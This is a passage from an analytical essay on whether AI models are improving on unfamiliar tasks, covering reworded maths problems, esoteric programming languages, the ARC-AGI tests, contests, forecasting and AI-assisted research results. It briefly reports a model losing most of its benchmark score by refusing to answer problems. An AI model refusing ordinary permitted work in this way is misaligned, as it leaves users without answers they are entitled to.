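The retest covered old models, so it cannot show whether newer ones have improved. Other studies suggest that the best of them have. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) reworded 130 harder mathematics problems in four ways each, keeping the numbers and the answers. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, while that of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell by 11.5 points. They also ran recent models on GSM-Symbolic, and every one scored lower. But they compared those scores with scores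 on GSM8K's test set rather than on the 100 source problems, so the choice of problems could explain part of the drop.

Changing a problem's structure hurts models' performance more than changing its wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 structural changes to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but some open-weight models fell to zero on some of the changes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, which the scores don't distinguish from failed reasoning.

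In August 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* tested models on the same 100 problems with seven families of changes, each applied at increasing strength. Stronger models largely handled changes in format and meaning, but they still did badly on questions with no valid answer, especially those based on an impossible premise. Leading models have therefore nearly closed the gap on reworded problems, which are new only as unseen examples of a familiar kind of problem.

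### Whether a gap is closing depends on the scale

Suppose a new generation of models raises scores on familiar tasks from 80% to 95% and scores on unfamiliar versions from 40% to 70%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 25, so progress seems faster on the unfamiliar tasks.

Measured by the odds of success, unfamiliar tasks have fallen further behind familiar ones. The odds rise from 4:1 to 19:1 on familiar tasks and from 2:3 to 7:3 on unfamiliar ones. The familiar odds were six times the unfamiliar odds in the old generation and are about eight times in the new one, so the gap in log-odds grows from about 1.8 to 2.1. It grows because the new generation makes a quarter as many errors as the old one on familiar tasks, but half as many on unfamiliar ones.

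The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points show how many more tasks AI can now do, and on that scale unfamiliar tasks gained 30 points and familiar ones 15. Extrapolating time horizons requires log-odds, because METR's formula uses them and the gap in log-odds is the penalty γ. If β is 0.6, as in the earlier illustration, the horizon on unfamiliar tasks would go from about an eighth of the familiar one to about an eleventh, though both horizons could still be growing quickly. The choice of scale can therefore change whether AI appears to be keeping pace on unfamiliar tasks.

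Kirtane and colleagues' results allow the same comparison on real data. The log-odds in this table follow from their published scores.

| Model | Original problems | Reworded problems | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 66.1% | 65.4% | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.6% | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 84.8% | 4.4 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.1% | 67.1% | 6.0 | 0.29 |
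| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 96.9% | 0.8 | 0.30 |

GPT-5's gap is much smaller than the DeepSeek model's in percentage points but about the same in log-odds. The top three rows are successive models of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the gap grew across them on both scales.

These differences are too small to establish a trend. With only 130 source problems, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about five points either way. GPT-5 made three errors on the 130 originals and 16 on the 520 reworded versions, so one more error on the originals would have made the two percentages equal. Near 100%, one ambiguous question or wrong answer in the key can also change the log-odds a lot. A convincing test of whether the two scores move in step would need several generations of models, many more problems, and scores well away from 0% and 100%.

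### Programming in languages that hardly anyone uses

Sharma and Chopra changed the task much more. They wrote 80 short programming problems and asked models to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which hobbyists had designed to be strange. A Brainfuck program uses eight symbols to move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs are two-dimensional grids. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs read like plays, and Unlambda has no variables. All five can in principle express anything that Python can.

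Public code in these languages is scarce. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare. AI developers also have no commercial reason to train models on these languages. Sharma and Chopra could not inspect the training data, so they use the scarcity on GitHub as evidence that the languages are unfamiliar to the models.

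They tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every model received the language's documentation. Some prompts added three solved examples. In other trials, the model saw its program's output and error messages and had up to five attempts. A solution counted only if it passed six tests.

In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems, while Qwen and Kimi solved 79. The best result in the esoteric languages was GPT-5.4's in Befunge-98, where it solved nine of 80 (11.2%). No model solved any problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels, and the three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. When the project went public in March 2026, its web page, *EsoLang-Bench*, presented the results as a sign that models write code from memorised training data rather than by genuine reasoning.

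One objection is that these languages are hard for everyone. Adding two numbers takes one line of Python, but a working Brainfuck program for the same problem can run to thousands of symbols, and a mistake in any of them can break it. Sharma and Chopra did not test human programmers, but one of them wrote reference solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and the software that runs the programs. This shows that a person can solve them, but not how quickly or after how many failed attempts.

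Sharma and Chopra answer this objection by arguing that AI has managed far harder things, including olympiad problems and some open research problems, so difficulty alone cannot explain scores this low. Their answer is weak because the tasks are hard in different ways. An olympiad proof may need a clever step, while a Brainfuck program requires keeping track of a long string of nearly identical symbols without error. The scarcity of public code does not predict the scores very well either. Whitespace has more public projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86), yet every model scored zero on Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra concede that to make a causal claim, they would need an invented language whose complexity they could match and whose presence in training they could control.

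### The same model with better tools

In June 2026 their group published a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), in which models worked as agents. An agent could edit files, run its programs any number of times and reuse its earlier work, and it had three chances to submit each solution. The group dropped Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

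| Language | GPT-5.4, best result from prompting | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.4's average rose from 5% to 99.7% on the same problems in the same languages. The model had not changed, so the first result measured what it could write with little chance to experiment, not a fixed limit on its ability to reason. The clearest case is the language Whitespace, where many of the original failures came from visible characters in programs that allow none. An agent that can generate and check a file can avoid that problem.

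The agents mostly succeeded by avoiding the unfamiliar language. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest ones wrote Python programs that produced the required code, a technique called metaprogramming. Asked to add two numbers in Brainfuck, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which the instructions had not suggested, and the generator's 24,500-character output passed every test.

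When Sharma and colleagues banned the technique, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. Those scores are still well above GPT-5.4's five in the earlier test, but far below the perfect scores in Python. The unrestricted result is the better guide to useful work, because a good human programmer would also write a generator. The restricted result is a better guide to how a model copes when it cannot translate a problem into something familiar, which is closer to what sceptics such as Benson-Tilsen have in mind.

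The experiment also separated knowing the strategy from being able to carry it out. Given a written description of the strategy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 of 80 problems in Brainfuck. A library of working helper code, which contained no solutions, raised that to 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from four to seven. Sonnet apparently had more trouble building a generator than thinking of using one.

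The six agents in the study scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repairs, but between 11% and 99.7% on the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 beat GPT-5.4 mini on the standard test, 76.8% to 73%, but lost to it on the esoteric languages, 11.3% to 32.5%. Models with similar scores on familiar work can therefore differ widely on unfamiliar work. These models were released at about the same time, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap between familiar and unfamiliar performance has been closing from one generation to the next. The jump between the March and June results doesn't show this either, because the test conditions also changed.

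### One unfamiliar test may not predict another

Even a reliable trend on esoteric languages would support a claim about novel tasks in general only if performance on different unfamiliar tasks tends to rise and fall together. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with a classic language task, in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. They trained models on one collection of sentence pairs and, during training, repeatedly tested them on seven others that each differed from it in some way. Researchers call such tests out-of-distribution.

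Scores on all the tests might rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove that effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each out-of-distribution score from the score on ordinary test items and kept the remainder:

remainder = actual score − score predicted from ordinary performance

They then calculated a partial correlation to check whether the remainders on two tests rose and fell together. A positive value would mean that models that did surprisingly well on one unfamiliar test also tended to do so on the other.

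The results showed no consistent pattern. Scores on two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The scores themselves also varied widely. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86% on one unfamiliar collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

This does not rule out a general rise in ability that improves scores on every unfamiliar test, because the method removes whatever ordinary performance can predict. It does cast doubt on treating γ as a single number that one test can measure. The evidence also comes only from two families of fairly small, older models, one language task, and changes within a single training run. Stronger models may be more consistent, but generalising from reworded mathematics or Brainfuck to novelty as a whole would require evidence that they are.

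### Measuring originality directly

The altered tasks all have answers that their designers already know. A model could do equally well on the familiar and unfamiliar versions and still never invent anything. Some researchers have therefore tried to score the originality of what models produce.

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined eight tests, such as listing unusual uses for a bottle, writing a story around given words and solving a programming problem without the usual techniques. It scored 17 models on quality, novelty and diversity. Newer models did better on all three, and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest overall score. Model size had a less consistent effect on novelty than on quality. In the Qwen2.5 family, the novelty score fell from 0.40 at 7 billion parameters to 0.34 at 32 billion, then rose to 0.49 at 72 billion, while quality rose at each step.

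The novelty measures often gave conflicting results. Models that found unusual solutions to programming problems were, if anything, slightly less likely to write stories with surprising turns. Hou and colleagues think this is because each test defines novelty differently. They also point out that newer models were trained on more recent text, which could help on measures that reward output unlike earlier content. Scores on these tests did rise, but it is hard to say what single ability, if any, has improved. None of the models is newer than early 2025.

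Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used a more precise definition. They counted the proportion of short word sequences in a model's output that never appeared in its training data, and called this originality, O. Another model rated the quality of the output, Q, on a scale from 0 to 1. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two:

novelty = 2OQ / (O + Q)

The formula gives a low score if either part is low, so neither random words nor a well-written copy counts as novel. The method requires public training data, which limited the study to small open models.

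Larger models scored higher on novelty, mostly because their output was higher in quality rather than more original. On puzzles that call for unusual uses of everyday objects, going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters in the OLMo family raised quality from 0.28 to 0.46, but originality, measured on five-word sequences, rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. In poetry, however, originality rose and quality fell slightly.

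The later version of the study, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, extended the comparison to models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models and further training after the initial stage again raised novelty by improving quality, but replacing OLMo with its successor OLMo-2 at the same size raised it by increasing originality. Asking for novelty in the prompt had much less effect, and often made the output more original but lower in quality.

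Demski expected creativity to grow with both model size and better training methods. These results support the prediction about training methods more than the one about size, at least for small models. However, they concern originality of wording, so an old idea in unusual words would score higher than a new idea in common words.

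## Scores on tests built from new tasks

Altered problems are still based on familiar ones, so a stricter test uses items that did not exist, or had no known answer, when developers trained the model. The AI researcher François Chollet has built the best-known series of such tests out of puzzles and small games. Mathematics competitions and forecasting tournaments also supply new questions every year.

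### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, a high level of skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at almost any single task with enough training data. A program that plays Go superbly after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a person who plays passably after fifty. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes AGI as a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves novel problems it was not designed or trained for. A system that could do most office jobs, but only after heavy training for each one, would not qualify.

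Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The test taker has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. In an invented example, each "before" grid contains several scattered shapes, and the "after" grid contains only the largest of them, recoloured to match the smallest. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children pick up by about the age of four, such as what an object is. Each puzzle has a new rule in the same format.

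ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format and makes the rules more complicated. People need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games, such as a maze with guards and patrols. The player sees a grid and has a few controls, but isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided resemblances to existing video games and checked their own games against each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

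Version 3 also scores efficiency. For each level that an AI completes, the formula is roughly:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as a capable person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run these tests, gives the human score on version 3 as 100%. That figure describes a group rather than a typical person, because ten people tried each game and the designers kept it if at least two finished it. Version 2 used a similar rule. Two people who took version 1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

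### From near zero to near perfect

| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Best contest entry | about 20% | — |
| 1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% | — |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3-preview | over 75% | — |
| 1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | — |
| 2 | Early 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.3% | $0.08 per puzzle |
| 2 | November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
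| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| 2 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | — |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | — |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | about $475 per game |
| 3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

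Most of these figures come from ARC Prize, but the o3-preview score comes from The Decoder and the DeepSeek score from eWeek. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Fable 5.2 result on version 3. The contest entries are specialised systems built for the test, while the others are general-purpose models.

Scores on version 3 depend heavily on the test set-up. All the scores in the table come from ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which a model can carry its visible notes from one move to the next but loses its private reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% when it could keep its reasoning and 70.3% in the standard set-up.

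AI still costs far more than people on these games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, compared with $475 for Astra. ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. But Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median covers only people who finished the level, which makes it harder to beat.

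### The flat line of 2025

In April 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, used ARC-AGI-2 as evidence against short timelines. In the comments, its author listed seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, all with scores of 0.0%. Only two newer reasoning models had scored above zero, both below 5%. The author wrote that a chart of these results would "mostly just be a flat line". METR's chart was rising steeply at the time, which the author thought was because METR's tasks were of a kind that AI already did well.

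Commenters replied that benchmark developers often pick tasks that current AIs fail, so we can infer little from a low score a few weeks after release. They also said that models might suddenly "grok" such puzzles within a generation or two, as had happened on other benchmarks. Both replies have held up well. Fifteen months after the test came out, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%.

Scores that stay near zero are weak evidence that models aren't improving, because steady improvement can produce them. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, it will solve about 0.6% of such puzzles. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 95% it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Its scores would look flat and then rise steeply, even though its skill at each step had improved steadily. This is also a reason not to read the later jump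 as a sudden leap in intelligence.

The post's author had agreed in advance that a high score would show incremental progress towards AGI, and that several years of low scores would show slow progress. By that standard, the result counts against the argument. It does not refute the post's overall prediction about 2030, which also relied on AI's small effect on productivity and on expert opinion. The author had also asked whether models that needed special training for these puzzles could really generalise, and that question still applies to the high scores.

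### Where the gains came from

There is good evidence that models have trained on ARC-like puzzles. ARC files store each colour as a number. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on version 2, the prompt did not mention ARC or include the colour code, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. ARC Prize concluded that its data was well represented in the model's training. It also described how a developer could go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. If this were repeated millions of times, most of the private test puzzles would resemble ones the model had already trained on.

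Gemini's use of the colour code proves exposure to ARC, but it does not show how much that exposure raised the score. Small specialised systems give some idea of what narrow preparation can achieve. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot, scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on version 2's public puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. The winning entry in the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on version 2's private puzzles, up from 24% the year before. None of these systems could draft a letter, so a high score on the grid puzzles does not require anything like general intelligence, although people put a great deal of thought into designing the systems.

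More computation also helped, particularly in 2025. The company Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in software that made it propose solutions, check them against the examples and try again. This raised the model's score on version 2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that accuracy had become mostly an engineering problem. Extra computation explains much less of the best scores on version 3. When Astra could keep its reasoning between moves, it scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting and 98.6% at the highest.

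Keeping that reasoning made a much bigger difference, and developers disagreed about whether it was fair. In July, The Decoder reported, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% because the official set-up discarded its reasoning after every action, and that in OpenAI's own set-up the model beat Opus 5. ARC Prize defended its approach as the same for every company, but now publishes results for both set-ups. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' complaint that Astra's near-perfect score relied on a software layer closed to rivals. This is a weak objection to comparing Astra with people, since a person playing an unfamiliar game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and the software contains no knowledge of the games. But the steep climb on version 3 between July and September was partly due to a change in test conditions. On the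 standard set-up, OpenAI's best score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% over those two months.

Software written with the games in mind is more suspect. In early tests by the foundation, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that their software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% on the easier public games. The software makes a model write its theory of the game as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. So models that failed most games on their own could already do the individual steps when someone supplied the method.

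By September Astra was doing something similar without being told to. It turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules, which it kept in its notes and used for planning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra, and that ARC Prize credits its lead to stronger logical reasoning. Much of the recent gain may therefore come from choosing a good method and sticking to it. This is still a real improvement on unfamiliar tasks, because people facing a new problem usually have to find a method too. This explanation also fits the Brainfuck programming experiments, in which the strongest agents came up with the idea of writing a generator on their own.

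A high score on version 2 was a poor guide to performance on version 3, which had a new format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on version 2 but 7.8% on version 3. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.5 points higher than Sol on version 2 and 55 points higher on version 3, in the standard set-up. Perhaps the models had learned to solve version 2's grid puzzles without learning to handle novelty in general. But version 3 also requires exploration and memory, which the grid puzzles did not test. The drop in scores could equally reflect a lack of those skills, which have little to do with novelty.

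*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) raises the possibility that reasoning models solve ARC-style puzzles without using the abstractions the designers had in mind. For example, a model could find a rule about numbers in a table that happens to give the same grid as a rule about shapes. Its correct answers might then not show how well it would do on puzzles where the number rule fails.

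### Newly written competition problems

A model that takes a mathematics or programming contest as soon as the problems appear cannot have memorised the answers. Contests also have an advantage over ARC, because their organisers choose problems to separate strong human contestants from weak ones and have no reason to favour problems that AI fails.

Systems that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not released earned gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. MathArena, a project that tests publicly available models on new competitions, found that the best of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 31% of the marks, below the bronze-medal threshold. In the same year, an AI solved every problem in the finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. Much smaller systems improved too. The freely available model FM-Pochi-32B reached bronze level on olympiad problems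 in summer 2026, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the team that built it and won the 2026 ARC contest.

Together with the perfect scores of July 2026, this is a clear rise in first-attempt scores on new problems. The olympiad has only six problems a year, so an easier sixth problem could explain some of the difference in top scores between years, but hardly all of it. The olympiad is now saturated, but its main limit as evidence is that its problems are new examples of a familiar kind. Training on past olympiads is legitimate preparation for both people and AI, but high scores after such training are weak evidence of how AI would perform on tasks with no past papers.

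### Questions about the future

In forecasting contests, entrants estimate the probability of events that have not happened yet, such as a particular candidate winning an election in Nepal, so nobody can train on the answers. But the subject matter is mostly familiar, and a forecaster can often do well by checking how frequently similar events have happened before.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on the same questions. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. Under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, a lead of that size on a yes-or-no question means giving the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability that the AIs gave it. Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported in December 2026 that the lead was 0.26 points by summer 2026, a statistical tie.

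Individual AI systems have improved as well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports that people took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup tournament and an AI came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer edition, in which AI systems finished first and second, according to AFP. A tournament of about fifty questions involves a lot of luck, so the team comparison is better evidence.

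These systems are usually general models with added software that guides them through a long research process. Metaculus estimated that such software helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. AI can also read hundreds of sources in minutes and never gets bored. These advantages can improve its forecasts without making it better at reasoning about unprecedented events.

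ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has attracted more criticism. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, described the problems in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* in early 2026. The human results date from a single round in 2024, while AI systems answer different, later questions, so a statistical adjustment has to account for the difference in difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. Because the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

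Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objections are sound, and most came from superforecasters who expected AI to pass the mark soon. The complaint about old human results does not apply to Metaculus, where AI and humans answer the same questions over the same period. The complaint about subject matter may apply in part. Astral Codex Ten's best guess in July was that, compared with the top people, AI was very slightly better in finance and very slightly worse in everything else.

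The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and people are already close to that limit. If AI scores level off near human scores, it may be because more skill would no longer improve the forecasts. We would then learn little from the plateau about AI's ability on other new tasks.

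### Tests chosen because AI fails them

ARC's tasks are chosen to be easy for humans and hard for AI. When ARC Prize (2025) launched version 2, it presented this as the test's advantage over benchmarks that require specialised knowledge. Choosing tasks this way works well for finding weaknesses, but it distorts any trend drawn from the results.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, and today's model can do 50 of them. Next year's model can do 60, because it learns 15 new ones but fails five it could do before. Across all 100 tasks, the score rises from 50% to 60%. But a designer who builds a test from the 50 tasks that today's model fails will see a rise from 0% to 30%. The progress is real, but it looks three times as large on this test. Today's model also looks incapable of anything new, even though it can do half of all the tasks.

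This bias affects both the flat scores of April 2025 and the steep climb that followed. People who cite the low launch scores as proof that AI cannot handle novelty are relying on the same biased sample as people who cite the climb as proof that it is quickly learning to. ARC Prize would not have launched a format that models already scored well on, but the size of the bias is hard to estimate because ARC Prize chose the format of each version more than it filtered individual items against AI.

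The other distortion begins after the test launches. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all reporting ARC scores when they released models, which gave them a reason to improve those scores. A puzzle format that was unfamiliar in March can have thousands of imitations in the training data by December. Later scores on the same test then measure how well models solve new puzzles of a familiar kind.

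ARC Prize tried to slow this down in version 3. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones use mostly different mechanics, so practising on copies of the public games should help less. But a developer could still train a model on a huge variety of invented games with unstated rules. That might make the model better at exploring unfamiliar places in general, or only at playing small games on grids, and its score on version 3 would not show which.

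### Whether first attempts are improving

Models' scores on each new test, before anyone has had time to prepare for it, would be a better measure of how they handle novelty. On the ARC series, these first-attempt scores show no sign of rising. The best reasoning systems had single-digit scores when version 2 appeared, and the best model scored 0.5% when version 3 did. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported only 0.43% for GPT-5.5. But ARC Prize looks for formats that defeat current models, so launch scores would likely be low even if models were handling most new formats better every year.

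The time that AI takes to recover is more informative. A model first passed 75% on version 1 after about five years, on version 2 after at most 15 months, and on version 3 after less than six months with reasoning kept between moves, or less than eight without. The time shortened even though the later versions were meant to be harder. Some of the speedup must come from the money and attention that developers now give to these tests, and some from techniques that carry over from one version to the next. It shows that the AI industry is getting faster at mastering new kinds of task, but not that a single model can master one when it first encounters it, and Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns the model.

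AI's first-attempt scores have clearly improved on contests whose questions aren't chosen because AI fails them. Olympiad results went from a missed problem to perfect scores in a year, and in forecasting AI went from clearly behind to tied. Because both use familiar kinds of question, the evidence that first-attempt scores are rising is strong only for new questions of familiar kinds. It is weak for new kinds of task because designers have published mainly the formats that models failed.

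Designers could correct for this by inventing several formats, testing existing models on all of them and publishing every result, including those for formats that proved easy. According to Faisal, ARC Prize instead plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

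## AI results on open research problems

Mathematicians and scientists posed open research problems for their own reasons, often decades ago, and nobody selects them because AI fails at them. They also have no answer key for a developer to train on. In early 2025, informed people could still doubt that a language model had ever produced a new insight. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

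### The evidence in early 2025

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, in April 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said they were the first models to give top scientists "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". RAND warned two months later that experts might struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI.

The examples available at the time were weak. When Demski asked online for novel insights from language models, one of the best answers was an immunologist's report about o1-pro, an earlier OpenAI model. It had suggested that doctors giving immunotherapy might be exhausting patients' T cells by stimulating them too often. The idea amazed the immunologist, but sceptics asked whether the idea had solved a known problem and whether it worked in practice. In another example, a model had supplied a step in a mathematical argument. Cole Wyeth, whose doubts had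 prompted Demski's question, thought the researchers could have supplied the step themselves. Months later he was still surprised that nobody had named a more convincing example, because he thought even blind trial and error should produce more original ideas.

Others replied that a few insights were enough to show that language models can have them in principle, and that the real issue was whether models could have them with any reliability. One sceptic said that mathematics would give clearer examples, because anyone can check a proof without running an experiment. In biology, a model might propose hundreds of ideas, most of them wrong, and the public might hear about only the one that impressed somebody.

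### From literature searches to famous problems

Each time OpenAI released a reasoning model, a Stanford mathematician asked Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, to try the same unsolved problem on it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*, every model up to mid-2025 failed, though the newest of them recognised that it had failed.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, said "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Two months later the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had found a real solution to an open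 problem in algebraic geometry without help, using techniques from a different part of the field (The Decoder, *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*).

In *First Proof* (2026), Mohammed Abouzaid, Andrew Blumberg, Martin Hairer and colleagues released ten questions from their unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six of them, in the majority opinion of the experts who assessed its answers. Because the list was fixed in advance, the four failures are also on record, which is rare in this field.

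Later in 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made 80 years earlier. The problem is to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart, and the model found a better arrangement than the one Erdős believed was essentially the best. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, called the disproof the only interesting result that AI had produced autonomously up to then.

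Litt's remark was soon out of date. The table lists some of the main results from the following autumn. The sources for September and October are Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The sources for November are NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the optimisation researchers Sophie Huiberts and Gil Kalai, and Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

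| 2026 | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI | A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| 6 October | OpenAI | Solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |
| 26 October | OpenAI, Anthropic | A disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about the limits of computation |
| November | Anthropic | A proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem |
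| 20 November | Anthropic | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers |
| 24 November | OpenAI | A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have |
| 24 November | OpenAI | A disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron |
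| 30 November | Anthropic | A faster quantum algorithm for problems related to new encryption standards, though too slow to break them in practice |

People contributed very different amounts to these results. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Riemann proof, worked with Claude for about six weeks. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives one example, in which Claude suggested how long to make a chain of "theta lifts", a tool for moving between different kinds of symmetric function. The Exponential Time Hypothesis result involved much less human help.

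### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Suppose there are n light switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. One rule might be that switch 4 is up or switch 7 is down. The task is to decide whether the switches can be set so that every rule is satisfied.

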